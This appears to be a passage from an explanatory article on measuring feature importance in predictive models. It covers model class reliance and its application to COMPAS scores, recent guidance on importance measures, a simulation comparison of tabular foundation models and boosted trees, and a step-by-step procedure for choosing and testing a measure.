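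Fisher and colleagues therefore propose model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance over all the good models in a class. The analyst chooses a class (such as all linear models), a reference model, and a tolerance ε. The good models are those whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. For each good model, reliance on a feature is the error after permuting the feature divided by the error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles. If even the highest reliance in the range is close to 1, any future model can omit the feature with little increase in error. If the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature.

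The ratio is undefined for x₁ − x₂ because that model's error is zero, but Fisher and colleagues also allow using the increase in error instead. For a linear model ax₁ + bx₂, the increase is 2a(1 − b) for x₁ and −2ab for x₂. Among all such models that explain at least 90% of the variation in s, it ranges from about 2.2 to 6.2 for x₁ and from about 0.8 to 3.7 for x₂.

Every model in the set relies more on x₁ than on x₂, even though the two ranges overlap, because the score of x₁ exceeds that of x₂ by 2a, which is always positive in this set. Anyone ranking features should therefore compare them within each model as well as looking at the ranges.

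Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the commercial program for predicting rearrest. They could not query COMPAS, but they had its scores for violent reoffending for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used 500 of these cases to train a flexible model to predict the scores, and the rest to measure reliance. They counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

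| | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Drop-and-refit, as a ratio | 0.94 | 1.87 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of a good model by at most 56% in these data, and some good models don't use them at all. Every good model relies substantially on age, prior offences and the type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in COMPAS scores.

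This is more cautious than ProPublica's analysis, which depended on a single linear model, but it still assumes that the class contains a good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on stand-ins for them that are missing from the data. Nobody outside the company can check that assumption. The result also doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. Fisher and colleagues counted prior offences among the acceptable features, but they point out that prior convictions may partly reflect race because arrest rates for some offences differ between groups.

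Fisher and colleagues also tested the method in simulations where the true relationship was curved but the class contained only linear models. With moderate curvature, the ranges covered the true reliance, while ordinary bootstrap intervals (from refitting one model to resampled data) had begun to fail. With stronger curvature, both failed, and more data generally made the problem worse by narrowing them around a wrong answer. The ranges were also two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. Computing the range is practical for linear models and some flexible ones, but they left how to compute it for neural networks as an open problem.

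### Recent guides and a test

Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend first defining importance as a property of the population, then choosing a way to estimate it, and then adding statistical guarantees. They propose that every measure should give a feature a score of zero if and only if the feature provides no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Drop-and-refit and conditional permutation meet this requirement in theory, and so do the coefficients of a correct linear model. The division of R² doesn't, because it credits features that only stand in for others. Correlation and the pattern also fail, because they give x₂ a score of zero even though it adds a great deal of information when combined with x₁.

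Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the requirement "minimal", but it assumes that a feature is important only if it provides information that the other features don't. A clinic that can afford only one blood test instead needs to know how well each test predicts by itself. The requirement also gives no importance to features that are exact copies of each other, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that the analyst has already removed or grouped them.

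They also argue that ordinary permutation importance meets the requirement, contrary to the common view that it measures only marginal association. The best possible predictor does not use a feature that adds no information, so shuffling that feature cannot worsen its predictions. But this holds only if the trained model doesn't use such features either. The random forests that Hooker and Mentch trained did use them, and shuffling made the forests predict in regions with no data.

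In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) recommend different measures for different decisions. For screening, judging a cheap measurement, or finding a substitute for missing data, they recommend a feature's predictive value by itself. For deciding whether to collect one more measurement, they recommend the predictive value a feature adds to the others. They recommend the Shapley division for sharing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing. If the only question is whether the outcome depends on the feature at all, a yes-or-no answer is enough.

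In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's example, the outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and a third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z. None of the three predicts anything alone. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z and every feature has a variance of 1, dropping Z reduces the explained variance by 0.19, dropping W reduces it by 1 and dropping Q doesn't change it. The Shapley shares are 0.23 for Z, 0.635 for W and 0.135 for Q. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that crediting Q is not an error, because Q improves predictions when W is available but Z is not.

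They then used simulated data to test how well trained models recover the true values. They compared three programs for boosted trees, a penalised linear model and two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a new table's labelled cases as context instead of training on them. They ran 50 repetitions of each of 48 scenarios, which differed in the number of cases, the number of features, the correlations between features and the shape of the relationship.

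Even when the measure matched the question, the models did not rank the features by importance perfectly. The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true importance, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-and-refit, curved relationships | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Drop-and-refit, interactions only | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
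| Shapley division, curved relationships | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

When the relationship was linear, the linear model identified the relevant features well and was also the most accurate predictor. It was much worse at identifying them when there were curved relationships or interactions. With drop-and-refit, its F1 score for identifying relevant features averaged 0.52 for curved relationships and 0.37 for interactions. The researchers gave every method the number of relevant features, which nobody knows in practice.

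More accurate models did not always give better importance scores. The foundation models predicted better on average than the boosted trees for every kind of relationship. But in the interaction scenario with 1,000 cases, 50 features and correlations of 0.9, drop-and-refit had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.57 with the foundation models and 0.75 with the boosted trees.

The boosted trees did badly when refitted to one feature at a time. When only interactions affect the outcome, no feature predicts it alone, so every score should be zero. On average, the absolute values of the trees' scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen had tuned the trees once on all the features and reused the settings, which may have made the single-feature models overfit. The comparison is therefore partly a test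 of that shortcut, and it may be worth retuning a model when refitting it for an importance score.

### A procedure for choosing a measure

Choosing a measure starts with a question that has a definite answer, such as "How much worse would our predictions of repayment be if we stopped asking for the card limit?" rather than "Is the card limit important?" The question should also specify whether it concerns one fixed model, the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or the population. *xplainfi* treats these as separate targets because each involves a different kind of uncertainty.

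The right measure depends on the question. A bank that wants to stop asking for card limits should refit the model without that feature and compare performance. If it is worried about typing errors in its current system, it should permute the card limit in the current model. An applicant who wants to know what another £1,000 would do needs the model's response to that change, which the coefficient gives in a linear model. Features that carry nearly the same information are best scored as a group.

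Importance estimates should also be reported with their uncertainty. For a fixed model, this can be estimated from differences in error across the cases of a single test set. Claims about a training procedure require repeated training on different samples. Because these samples overlap, an ordinary t-test understates the uncertainty, and *xplainfi* provides a corrected version. It cites recommendations of 10 to 15 refits for permutation importance and 25 for the corrected test in general. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for permutation importance. They favour conditional permutation for scientific work because it can reliably identify irrelevant features if either the predictive model or the model of the features is good.

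Testing many features also produces false positives. With 20 irrelevant features and independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look important, so the analyst should correct for the number of tests. If different models predict about equally well, the analyst should report the range of importance scores across those models. For claims about the population, Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise averaging the models' predictions before computing importance, instead of averaging their importance scores.

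The bank should check any claim about its model by changing the model's inputs. For example, to test a claim that the model ignores the card limit, the bank can change the limit on a few hundred real forms and see whether any score changes. The changes should be realistic, and the bank should also change related entries together with the limit, in case the limit matters only in combination with them.

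Deleting a feature and recording the loss of accuracy can confirm that a model uses the feature, but not that the feature is related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues make this point about such tests, which people often use to judge explanations. In the example, setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the squared error from 0 to 1, although x₂ is unrelated to s. Showing that card limits predict repayment requires data on borrowers, and showing that raising the limits would change repayment requires an experiment or a causal argument.
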